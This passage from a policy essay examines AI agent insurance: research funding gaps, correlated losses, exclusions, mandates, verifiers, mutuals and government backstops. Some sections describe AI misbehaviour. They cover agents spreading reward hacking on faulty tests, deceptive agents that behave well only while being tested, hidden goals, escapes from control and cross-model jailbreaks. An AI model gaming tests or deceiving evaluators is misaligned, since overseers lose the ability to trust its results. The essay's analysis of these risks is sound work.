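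Liability doesn't fix this. It can make a developer pay for harm its own system causes, but it doesn't pay the developer for harm its research prevents elsewhere. Weil, one of the strongest supporters of liability for AI companies, concedes this limit and suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy instead.

Trout adds that safety research has large upfront costs. A $10 million study costs the same whether its results protect one agent or ten million, so a small vendor can't sensibly pay for one even if the vendor would benefit from the results.

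An insurer that funds research alone shares the savings with its competitors, and it gains even less when most of the losses are uninsured. Suppose a $10 million study would prevent $1 billion of losses from agents that trigger failures in each other. If insurance covers 5% of those losses, insurers as a group save $50 million, and an insurer with a tenth of the market saves $5 million. That insurer would lose $5 million by paying for the study alone, even though society would gain 100 times what the study cost. The insurers could all profit by splitting the cost, but if their policies exclude this kind of loss, they save nothing and have no financial reason to contribute.

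Insurance becomes more useful once someone else has paid to develop a test. If a cheap, reliable test for deception existed, an insurer could require it as easily as a test for made-up answers, and so spread it to thousands of companies that would never have funded the research.

### Fifty people

The gap is wide for failures among many agents, such as when agents fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals, or cooperate against their users' interests. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. They don't explain how they got this number, so it is best read as an informed guess. It is informed because the group includes people from several of the universities and AI companies where such researchers would work.

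Testing agents one at a time can miss these failures. In one reported experiment, the same scam targeted two agents, and each correctly judged it to be fake, so each would have passed a test of whether it could recognise the scam. But the agents agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

A feedback loop can also involve people. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web during later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. A vendor testing a private copy of the chatbot would not have seen this, because the problem depended on what thousands of people had posted online.

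If each of the fifty researchers costs $300,000 a year, the whole field costs $15 million a year, which is as much as AIUC has raised from investors. A tenth of the money in the large case would pay for more than a hundred additional researchers. Money from the AI insurance market could therefore eventually triple the size of the field, but a vendor buying a certificate and an insurer protecting its own profits have better uses for it.

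### Do ordinary tests prepare anyone for severe failures?

Optimists reply that work on ordinary failures will carry over to severe risks, so insurers don't need to fund research on severe risks directly. Trout and colleagues call the market for insuring everyday agents the "proving ground" for insuring model providers' most extreme risks. Both kinds of insurance need incident data, standards, audits, technical tests and monitoring. The main difference Trout and colleagues expect is that insurers would put less effort into making the process cheap and more into technical work with each model provider, because there are only a few of them.

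The argument is strongest for logs and payment caps. A log that lets an insurer trace a wrong refund to a particular action would also help investigators reconstruct how an agent got around a security restriction. A payment cap limits losses whether the agent misreads the policy, obeys a thief or pursues its own goal. Companies that install these controls to get insurance would already have them if more dangerous agents arrived.

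Tests of behaviour are better at measuring mistakes than at detecting deception. An agent that misunderstands the returns policy will make about as many mistakes in a realistic test as it does at work, because it isn't trying to hide them. A deceptive agent might recognise the test and behave well until it is over, in which case passing 900 tests would show only that it can tell when it is being tested.

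Testers' limited access to models is another problem. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. Someone testing a vendor's agent can usually only send it messages too, because the model provider keeps the model's inner workings private.

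Knowledge of the subject also matters. A tester who has spent three years getting AI refund agents to make mistakes has learned useful things about manipulating a model over a long conversation, but not how to judge whether its advice on growing a virus would work.

An experiment could show how much experience with ordinary failures helps auditors find severe ones. Researchers could plant severe faults in a set of agents, such as a tendency to hide failed tasks or to recruit other agents into breaking a rule. They would then ask three groups to find the faults: auditors who test agents for insurers, specialists in severe risks, and good software engineers with neither background. If the auditors found 60% of the faults and the engineers 30%, that would be evidence that the auditors' experience helps a lot. If both groups found 30%, the result would not support the optimists' view that it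 helps.

Insurers could also check whether one kind of failure predicts another in agents they have already tested. If the agents that most often exceed their authority in refund tests are also the ones that most often work around security restrictions, a cheap refund test would give some warning of security problems. AIUC's quarterly test results would be a good place to start, if AIUC shared them with outside researchers.

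## Why do correlated and catastrophic losses fall outside private cover?

Even an insurer that knew from testing which agents were most dangerous could go bankrupt if thousands of ordinary agents failed at the same time. Pooling customers' risks doesn't protect it from a fault in a model that most of them use, or from a single loss larger than all its premiums combined. Insurers protect themselves with low coverage limits and exclusions, but these also remove much of their reason to test for the worst failures.

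### What a small correlation does to 10,000 policies

If an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, it expects 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, yearly claims typically differ from that average by about $10 million (the standard deviation). They would exceed $130 million in fewer than one year in 300.

Now suppose the losses have a pairwise correlation of 0.05. Correlation is 0 for unrelated losses and 1 for losses that always happen together. In this example, when one customer has a loss, the chance that any other customer has one rises from 1% to about 6%. The assumption isn't extreme, since flood claims in different US counties have an average correlation of about 0.04. Even this low correlation raises the standard deviation to about $223 million, more than twice the expected claims.

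For n policies that each have a chance p of a claim and a correlation ρ with one another, the formula is:

standard deviation of the number of claims = √( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

The term in square brackets is 1 when losses are uncorrelated. With 10,000 policies and a correlation of 0.05, it is about 501, so the standard deviation is about 22 times larger (the square root of 501) than it would be without correlation. Because the term grows with the number of policies, selling more of them eventually stops reducing the risk per policy.

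| Policies sold | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | 99% of expected claims | 243% |
| 10,000 | $100 million | 10% | 223% |
| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | 1% | 222% |

A single model fault could cause even larger losses. If it cost 80% of the 10,000 customers $1 million each, the insurer would owe $8 billion, 80 times the claims it expects in a normal year.

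An insurer holds capital, money beyond what it needs for expected claims, to survive bad years. Trout and colleagues note that regulators typically require enough to cover a once-in-200-years loss. If losses are independent, the insurer needs about $26 million. If investors want a 10% annual return on that money, the capital costs $2.6 million a year, or $260 per policy. The premium would be about $10,300 before staff costs.

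If the $8 billion shock has a 1% chance of happening each year, each customer's expected loss rises from $10,000 to $18,000, but the cost of capital rises much more. Premiums would supply about $0.9 billion of the $8 billion, so investors would have to supply the other $7.1 billion, at a cost of $710 million a year. The premium would be about $89,000, almost five times the customer's expected loss, and many customers would sensibly go without insurance. Doubling the number of policies would double the cost of the shock to $16 billion and leave the price of each policy unchanged.

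Pooling can fail for very large losses even when they are independent. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, study losses with "fat tails", meaning that the chance of a loss above x falls only in proportion to x^−α, where α is a constant. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is only ten times as rare. An insurer might then see a loss above $1 million once in 100 years, above $10 million once in 1,000 years and above $100 million once in 10,000 years. Each tenfold range of loss sizes adds the same amount to the expected cost, so an insurer that has seen only small losses may have missed most of that cost.

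When the tail index α is 2 or less, the average of past losses is unstable however many years it covers, and combining policies doesn't make the tail thinner. Kousky and Cooke found signs of this in US flood claims, where the totals for random groups of 50 records had tails about as fat as those of single records.

Nobody knows whether losses from AI agents have tails like this. CSIS points out that AI losses already range from C$812 for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic. But the first came from a chatbot's mistake and the second was a copyright settlement, so they are little help in estimating how much an agent's worst mistake could cost.

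### Where a shared failure could start

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues. If the three had equal shares, a fault at one would hit about 27% of the insurer's customers and cost up to $2.7 billion. A fault would hit 80% of customers only if it affected all three providers or if an unusually large share of the customers relied on the same one. Some customers would also lose much less than $1 million. The $8 billion shock is therefore a severe case, but even a third of it would be 27 times expected claims.

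A provider can cause trouble for all its customers without an outage. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Governments can also remove a model from the market. CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Businesses that lose a model this way must all switch to one they have tested less.

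Customers who use different models may still share other services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Many agents also depend on the same few tools. Researchers found a flaw in one of these, Salesforce's Agentforce, that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on it. In 2024, a bad update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues estimated the US losses at tens of billions of dollars.

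Researchers have found prompts that get past the safeguards of many models from several providers, and have built malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to other software. So far, these attacks have been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

Changes in the law can also raise everyone's losses. If an appeals court made businesses liable for all bad advice from their AI agents, insurers would face more claims under policies they had already priced. Switching to another model wouldn't reduce this liability. Unexpected changes in liability law contributed to the near collapse of US general liability insurance in the 1980s.

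One bad event can also produce claims under policies that normally have little to do with each other. Ordinary storms in Florida often cause either wind damage or flooding, but a severe hurricane causes both. Kousky and Cooke call this tail dependence, and note that Hurricane Katrina led to claims for cargo, floating casinos and workers' injuries. A serious model fault could similarly lead to claims under cyber, professional liability and directors' policies. An insurer that had limited its AI policies could still owe far more than those limits through silent cover.

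### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

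Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours submitted in the previous round, and one agent in each network was set up to always cheat. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

This connection is much stronger than the one in the insurance example, where one customer's loss raised another's chance of a loss from 1% to 6%. It also means that testing one agent alone can be badly misleading. The same model cheated only 7% of the time when it worked alone, but 94% of the time after it saw that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer rejected almost all of the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

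The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and cheating on a test isn't an insured loss. Agents at different companies would usually see less of each other's work than agents in the experiment did, although many companies build on the same public code.

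### Backups, patches and warnings

Several things make shared failures smaller. According to Trout and colleagues, most developers of AI applications keep a backup ready with a second model provider. If half the 8,000 affected customers switched in time, the shock would cost $4 billion instead of $8 billion. Each provider also runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways.

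But a backup helps only if the business notices the failure. An outage is obvious within minutes, but a model that starts approving slightly too many refunds may go unnoticed for weeks. Backups could also fail if thousands of businesses switched to the same provider in the same hour.

Fast patching limits how long a hidden flaw can do damage. Asbestos injured people for decades before the claims arrived, but developers replace much of the software behind AI agents every few months. Attackers have also become faster. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, in which the time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Companies that install patches within hours have less time to test them, and a bad patch can become the shared fault, as it did with CrowdStrike.

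In Vaid's networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds when honest agents warned the others that the test was faulty, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. A company could build such warnings into a team of agents quite cheaply, but getting agents to trust warnings from another company's agents would be harder.

An insurer can also limit how many of its customers depend on the same provider, but only if it knows which models, cloud services and tools they use. Trout and colleagues write that nobody tracks this systematically. They think the risk of shared losses is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly. But CSIS quotes the insurance scholars Abraham and Sharkey, who predict that concerns about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted".

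### How insurers keep shared losses out

For now, insurers rely mostly on low limits and exclusions. If the insurer in the example cut its limit from $1 million to $250,000, the shock would cost $2 billion instead of $8 billion. The insurer's expected claims and premiums would fall by about the same proportion, so the shock would be just as large relative to a normal year. A customer with a $1 million loss would have to pay $750,000 itself.

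Some limits apply only to one kind of loss. QBE caps cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act at 2.5% of the policy limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. A $10 million policy would therefore pay at most $250,000 towards such fines.

Insurers worry much more about many losses at once than about one large loss. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's agent, but not a thousand losses from one provider's mistake. At $400 million each, a thousand losses would cost $400 billion. Reinsurance helps less than usual because a reinsurer that covers 50 insurers could receive claims from all of them for the same fault.

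Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that start with a failure at the model provider. In the example, this would remove the shock and cut the premium from $89,000 to about $10,300. This is a strong commercial argument for the exclusion, since many more businesses could afford the cheaper policy. But they would have no cover for a failure they can do little to prevent.

Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb, by contrast, agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes "widespread" ones that could affect many customers at once. Under such a clause, a retailer that might receive $1 million for an isolated agent failure could get nothing if thousands of other companies had the same problem.

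### Who can prove where the failure began?

Suppose a retailer's insurance policy excludes failures that begin with the model provider. The provider updates the model on Thursday, the vendor that built the retailer's agent changes the agent's instructions on Friday, and over the weekend the agent pays out $2 million in wrong refunds. The insurer blames the model and denies the claim, which the retailer disputes because it believes the new instructions were at fault.

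An investigator would start by running the same refund requests through the model without the vendor's software. If the model alone approves 3% of the bad requests and the complete agent approves 30%, the vendor's changes made the problem worse, although the model also makes mistakes without them. The investigator would then have to check the data the vendor trained the agent on, the documents the agent looked up and the instructions it was given.

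Most of this is impossible without logs, because by the time the investigator arrives, the provider may have replaced the model and a web page that misled the agent may have changed. Even with good logs, the policy has to specify how much of the failure must come from the model before the exclusion applies. In the United States, the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so without evidence it may have to pay for losses it meant to exclude.

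This gives insurers a good reason to require logs, which also help a business understand and fix its agent. But detailed investigations are expensive, and Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify one.

Applying a "widespread" exclusion requires different evidence. The retailer can use its logs to show what its own agent did, but not whether other companies had the same failure. An insurer can look for similar claims among its own customers, but it may know nothing about claims made to other insurers. If the clause excludes any event that could have become widespread, the two sides may also disagree about whether this one could have.

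Insurers and customers can disagree about how many losses there were. Suppose a faulty agent makes 200 wrong payments of $20,000 each, under a policy with a $25,000 deductible per loss and a $1 million limit. If the payments count as separate losses, each is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing, but if they count as one loss of $4 million, it pays $1 million. Policies use aggregation clauses to settle this, but judges find them difficult. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the two plane strikes were one event or two. With AI, one bad dataset might be the common cause of different mistakes at different times.

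Disputes like these can last for years. The drug company Merck claimed roughly $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, and its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. An appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. According to CSIS, the two sides settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and the day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case. Many small businesses couldn't wait that long to learn whether a claim would be paid.

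### When is a loss uninsurable?

Some losses are too large for private insurers. As a rule of thumb, Trout and colleagues put the limit at about $50 billion. They expect a disaster that costs a little over $10 billion to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. By their estimates, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost it about $20 trillion.

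The $50 billion line is less certain than it looks because it measures total damage, and insurers usually pay for only part of that. Insurers worldwide paid more than $100 billion for natural disasters in 2024, so they can raise very large sums. But those claims came from many separate storms, fires and floods, and insurers have decades of data on such events. They are much less willing to risk as much on one AI failure.

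A loss can also be too uncertain to price. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when nobody can give a reliable probability, and Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that this applies to many AI risks. Tran expects private insurers to cope with harms that have clear victims and measurable costs, such as financial losses from a chatbot's false answers. Insurers are less likely to cover complex harms that spread across countries or build up slowly.

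How much capital the insurer must hold depends heavily on how likely the $8 billion shock is. Suppose one expert puts its chance at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 250. Under the rule about 1-in-200-year losses, the insurer must hold about $7 billion if the first expert is right, but less than $50 million if the second is, because the shock would then be too rare to count. Even ten years without a shock would barely help the insurer choose between the estimates, since the chance of that is 90% on the first and 96% on the second.

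Insurers can sometimes deal with uncertainty by charging more, as nuclear insurers seem to have done in the 1970s. This works only if customers will pay the extra and insurers have enough information to decide who should pay it. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright, including those for the largest possible loss and for what insurers can find out about their customers.

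Finally, a disaster could be so severe that no one is left to pay a claim or receive the money. An insurer could promise $1 trillion in the event of human extinction without setting aside any money, because nobody would ever collect. Even if the insurer had more capital or better data, the promise would be worthless to the customer and would give the insurer no reason to prevent the disaster.

Insurers can lose the incentive to prevent larger losses even when those losses fall far short of human extinction. An insurer that would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Beyond that point it is judgment-proof, like the companies it insures, because it can't pay the additional damages.

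Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that insuring related, smaller disasters could help prevent it. If an insurer had to pay $20 million whenever an agent escaped its developer's control and damaged another company's systems, the insurer would want to prevent escapes. Precautions against these escapes might also stop a far worse one. This seems right if both kinds of escape have similar causes, but an agent that deliberately hid its abilities until it could do serious damage might not cause any smaller claims first.

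### A $6 billion theft and a $50 million limit

A loss at a single company can exceed the limits of AI insurance policies. For example, hackers could spend months breaking into a cryptocurrency exchange, take over one of its AI tools along the way, and steal $6 billion.

If the other steps needed no AI, an insurer could argue that the loss was not mainly an AI failure and belonged under a crime or cyber policy.

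Even if an AI insurer accepted the claim, the largest specialist policies pay about $50 million, or 0.8% of the loss, which would leave the exchange short by $5.95 billion. The theft would be far below the $50 billion line, so private insurers could cover it in principle. But it would equal more than a third of the premiums that cyber insurers worldwide collect each year, and no insurer would want to risk that much on one customer.

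### Why test for a loss you won't pay?

A policy limit also caps what an insurer can gain from preventing a loss. Suppose the limit is $50 million, and a test and the repairs that follow would halve a 1% yearly chance of a loss. The table shows how much the insurer would save on average each year.

| Loss if the agent fails | What the insurer would pay | Insurer's yearly saving from the test |
|---|---|---|
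| $10 million | $10 million | $50,000 |
| $50 million | $50 million | $250,000 |
| $6 billion | $50 million | $250,000 |
| $6 billion, but the policy excludes it | Nothing | Nothing |

If the test and repairs cost $2 million a year, the insurer wouldn't pay for them in any of these cases. A rich company that stood to lose $6 billion of its own money would save about $30 million a year, so it should buy the test without pressure from an insurer.

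The problem is worse when the losses fall on other people. Suppose a vendor with $1 million in assets sells an agent that could cause $6 billion of damage to outsiders. The $2 million test would prevent $30 million a year in expected harm, but it would save the vendor only $5,000 a year and its insurer $250,000. Neither has a financial reason to buy it, even if they split the cost.

Insurers have even less reason to pay for work that reduces the size of a disaster but not its likelihood. If a new safeguard cut the worst possible loss from $6 billion to $600 million, the insurer would still owe $50 million. The same is true of work to stop a model fault from spreading between companies, if the policy excludes shared failures. An insurer that excludes failures at the model provider saves nothing by testing the provider's model, even though a fault in that model could hurt the most people.

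Safeguards that insurers require against smaller losses can also prevent some very large ones. A payment cap that an insurer requires to prevent $10 million mistakes could also stop a $6 billion theft. But the insurer will choose the cheapest safeguard that prevents the losses it pays for, and it won't check whether that safeguard would stop a stronger attacker.

An insurer would have more incentive to reduce very large losses if it paid 1% of any loss up to $5 billion instead of the first $50 million. It would still owe at most $50 million, but it would save money whenever a customer made its worst possible loss smaller. Such a policy would be hard to sell, because a customer with a $10 million loss would get only $100,000.

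## Could compulsory insurance, an industry mutual or state backing widen what is covered and tested?

An insurer with a $50 million limit gains very little from preventing a $6 billion loss. Governments could change that by making developers buy much more insurance, by helping developers insure one another, or by promising to pay for the part of a disaster that private insurers can't. Other industries have tried all three. Several American proposals in 2026 relied instead on licensed private inspectors, who would assess AI systems without insuring them.

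### A shallow mandate and a deep one

Massachusetts began requiring car owners to carry liability insurance in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Trout compares two designs for a similar law for AI, and thinks such a law could do a lot of good or almost none, depending on its details.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
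| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including a captive that covers only its parent company | Only insurers with a high credit rating, and no such captives |

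Trout expects the first design to change little. Competing insurers would sell the cover, and most would wait for claims before making much effort to understand the risk. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would meet the requirement through their own captive insurers, which would do little or nothing to make them more careful.

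The second design gives an insurer much more to lose. The $2 million test from the earlier example would halve a 1% yearly chance of a $6 billion loss. With a $100 million limit, the test saves the insurer $500,000 a year, so the insurer won't pay for it. With a $2 billion limit, the test saves $10 million a year. A mandate also lets an insurer make a customer safer without worrying that the customer will then drop its cover.

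Such a policy would be hard to find. From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with a typical 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. He thinks insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, and a mandate requiring that much would then work as a ban. CSIS describes a similar effect on Iran's oil exports in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so exports plummeted when sanctions cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil.

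Weil is less worried about this, arguing in his July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is reasonable when the premium reflects real danger, but insurers also charge more, or refuse to sell, when they don't understand a risk, and then a careful developer has to slow down too.

Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a more expensive joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the government makes insurers cover a risk together. He gives American Nuclear Insurers as a precedent. Either the mutual or the association would probably be the only insurer in its market, so competitors couldn't take the savings from its safety research.

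A monopoly insurer could also hold safety back. Under negligence law, courts tend to judge a company's care by what its industry normally does. If the only insurer funds research that proves a new safeguard works, every customer without that safeguard becomes easier to sue. Trout expects such an insurer to help careless developers reach the industry's standard, but warns that it might oppose raising the standard. Strict liability would remove this problem, because a developer would owe the same damages whatever its competitors did. A legislature that wants more testing from a mandate may therefore have to change liability law too.

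### Inspectors with a licence

Several American lawmakers prefer independent verification organisations ("verifiers"), private bodies that the government licenses to check whether AI systems or their developers meet a safety goal. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea and promotes it. The table compares four versions.

| Proposal | Must developers take part? | What does a developer gain? | Status |
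|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Evidence it can use when someone sues over an injury or property damage | Law, starting in October 2027 |
| Ohio's House Bill 628 | No | A presumption that it isn't liable, which only strong evidence of serious misconduct or deceit can overturn | In committee in early August 2026 |
| California's Senate Bill 813 | No | A shield from liability | Failed in 2026 |
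| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, if they are very large | Nothing extra, but it avoids fines of up to $1 million a day | Introduced in July 2026 |

Connecticut's pilot has gone furthest. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure it. A company can use its verification in court only against private claims for the harms that the verifier checked. The verification doesn't help if the state sues, or if the company acted recklessly or ignored repairs that the verifier ordered.

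The state can withdraw its approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This gives the verifier a reason to be careful, but the penalty comes only after the harm. The state must finish evaluating the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. That is long enough to see whether companies sign up, but far too short to measure any change in how often rare disasters happen.

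The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go beyond a voluntary scheme. Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess how they control catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The verifier would report at least every six months. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers weapons assistance, crimes an AI system commits with no meaningful human oversight, and escapes from human control.

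Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Fathom supports it, partly because the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. But the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over the catastrophes they failed to foresee. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. If a model that passed a verifier's assessment caused $6 billion of damage, the verifier might lose its licence and fees, while an insurer that had covered the model up to $2 billion would lose that full amount.

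Weil objects to licensed private verifiers because developers would choose and pay them, giving them a reason to be lenient. Supporters expect the licensing authority to catch lenient verifiers, but Weil points out that the authority would need enough expertise to question their technical judgements. Lawmakers turned to private verifiers because governments lack that expertise. Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer could employ the same specialists or hire the same verifier, but it would lose money if they were wrong. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

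Weil says this could be done with an amendment to the FRONTIER Act. He concedes that it wouldn't work for risks too large for any insurer to cover. For those risks he wants public oversight, and he wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. He co-authored the AIUC-led report, so his essay isn't entirely independent of AIUC's work.

CSIS defends verifiers in a paper that Fathom funded, arguing that they would need a licence, whereas credit rating agencies had no comparable public supervision before 2008. It says Connecticut and Ohio bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check, but Connecticut's text only requires verifiers to be independent and to have conflict-of-interest policies. CSIS makes a better point about insurers, which could use a verifier's report and still have their own money at risk. This would work best if the insurer,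 not the developer, chose the verifier.

### Developers that insure one another

A mutual would give developers a direct interest in one another's safety. Trout and colleagues propose a non-profit insurer that the leading AI developers would own, with traditional insurers and reinsurers as partners. They model it on NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. He also suggests that AI companies could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear operators do.

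A mutual could also pay for research that no single developer would fund. If a $10 million study saved each of five developers $6 million in claims, the mutual could charge each of them $2 million. Members would also get back any money left over after claims and costs.

Five members are too few for a mutual to spread the risk well. If each has a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion claim, the mutual would pay an average of $100 million a year, but a single claim would equal 20 years of those average payments. The mutual would need a large reserve or the right to bill its members after a disaster. If one fault hit two members at once, the other three might also get into financial trouble by covering the claims.

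The members would also be disciplining themselves. A developer that supplied a third of the mutual's money could threaten to leave if an inspection went badly. INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant. An AI mutual would need similar support. The FRONTIER Act could provide some, since it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for an initial period of up to 45 days.

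Cooperation on safety can also turn into collusion. Developers in a mutual would need to share test results and details of their failures. They might also discuss release dates, or agree on a standard too expensive for a new competitor to meet. If insurance were compulsory, the mutual could keep that competitor out of the market by refusing to insure it. The government could reduce this danger by making the mutual accept any developer that met published conditions. The government would also have to decide which agreements were legal, because a joint decision to delay dangerous models might improve safety but break competition law.

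### How the nuclear industry shares a disaster

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines private insurance, payments shared across the industry and government support. Private insurers had refused to cover nuclear power by themselves, and companies were reluctant to build plants without cover. The table shows the act's three layers, using figures from Trout and colleagues, and the AI version they sketch.

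| Layer | Who pays | Nuclear power | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | About $500 million | About $500 million |
| Second | The whole industry | About $13 billion | Low tens of billions of dollars |
| Third | The government | Losses above that | Losses above that |

The industry pays the $13 billion only after a serious accident at one reactor, when the owners of every licensed reactor share the cost. With more than 90 reactors in the country, that comes to roughly $140 million per reactor. If five AI developers had to share a $20 billion layer equally, each would owe up to $4 billion. The largest could probably raise that much, but a smaller one might go bankrupt because of a competitor's mistake.

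These layers can create good incentives to test. With a $20 billion industry layer, private insurers would pay $500 million of a $6 billion loss and the industry would pay the other $5.5 billion. The $2 million test would then save the insurers $2.5 million a year and the industry $27.5 million, so either group would have reason to pay for it.

Insurers and developers would have no financial incentive to reduce the losses that the government covers. In a $100 billion disaster, they would pay $20.5 billion and taxpayers $79.5 billion. If a new safeguard reduced the damage to $30 billion, taxpayers would save $70 billion, but insurers and developers would still pay $20.5 billion. They would, however, have a good reason to make the disaster less likely.

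Price-Anderson has cost taxpayers little so far, and Trout and colleagues report that it has earned the government a modest profit. But no American nuclear accident has been expensive enough to reach the industry's layer, so nobody knows how well the upper layers would work.

### Terrorism insurance after 11 September

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurance policies covered terrorism without charging for it. After the attacks, insurers excluded it, much as they are now doing with AI. Many bank loans required cover that borrowers could no longer buy, which stopped major construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues put the direct loss of life and property at about $56 billion in 2026 dollars, little more than a third of the total economic cost. They attribute most of the rest to public fear, and think the loss of insurance made it worse.

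Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares insurers' losses from a major attack, up to $100 billion in total losses a year. Trout and colleagues credit this programme with giving insurers the confidence to return to the market, but they also call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

A subsidy like this would probably do more harm in AI. The owner of an office tower has little control over whether terrorists attack the city, so cheap insurance doesn't make an attack much more likely. An AI developer, by contrast, decides how to train its model, how long to test it and when to release it. If the government covers the developer's worst losses for free, the developer has less reason to be careful in these decisions.

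### What would CSIS's backstop do?

CSIS prefers the nuclear design for this reason. It wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, a promise to pay losses above a set level, with private insurers and the industry paying first. The law would specify which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and which official can declare a catastrophe. CSIS warns that lawyers could otherwise argue over the definition for a decade.

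It also proposes creating an incident database first, then a national map of the AI losses that businesses can't insure. State regulators would set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's of London began requiring for cyber losses in 2019. Congress would then know which losses, if any, needed a backstop. These early steps are useful even if no backstop follows, because a business that knows it has no cover can look for some.

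Abraham and Sharkey expect the private market to develop without a government backstop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But even a backstop that never pays out could expose the public to risk, because a developer that expects the government to pay may take more risks for years before anything goes wrong.

Trout and colleagues make a stronger reply, arguing that the government already acts as the insurer of last resort because it can't credibly promise to abandon the public after a disaster. A formal backstop would let it ask for something in return, such as better security, more openness or a premium. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models, including tests that no private company could run.

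The premium the government charges matters most. If the $100 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the government's expected cost is $795 million a year. If it charges nothing, it subsidizes AI developers. If it charges the full amount but halves the premium for any developer that proves it has halved its risk, developers would together save almost $400 million a year if they all did so, which would pay for a lot of testing. However, the government would have to estimate the risk to set the premium, and private insurers can't do this well either.

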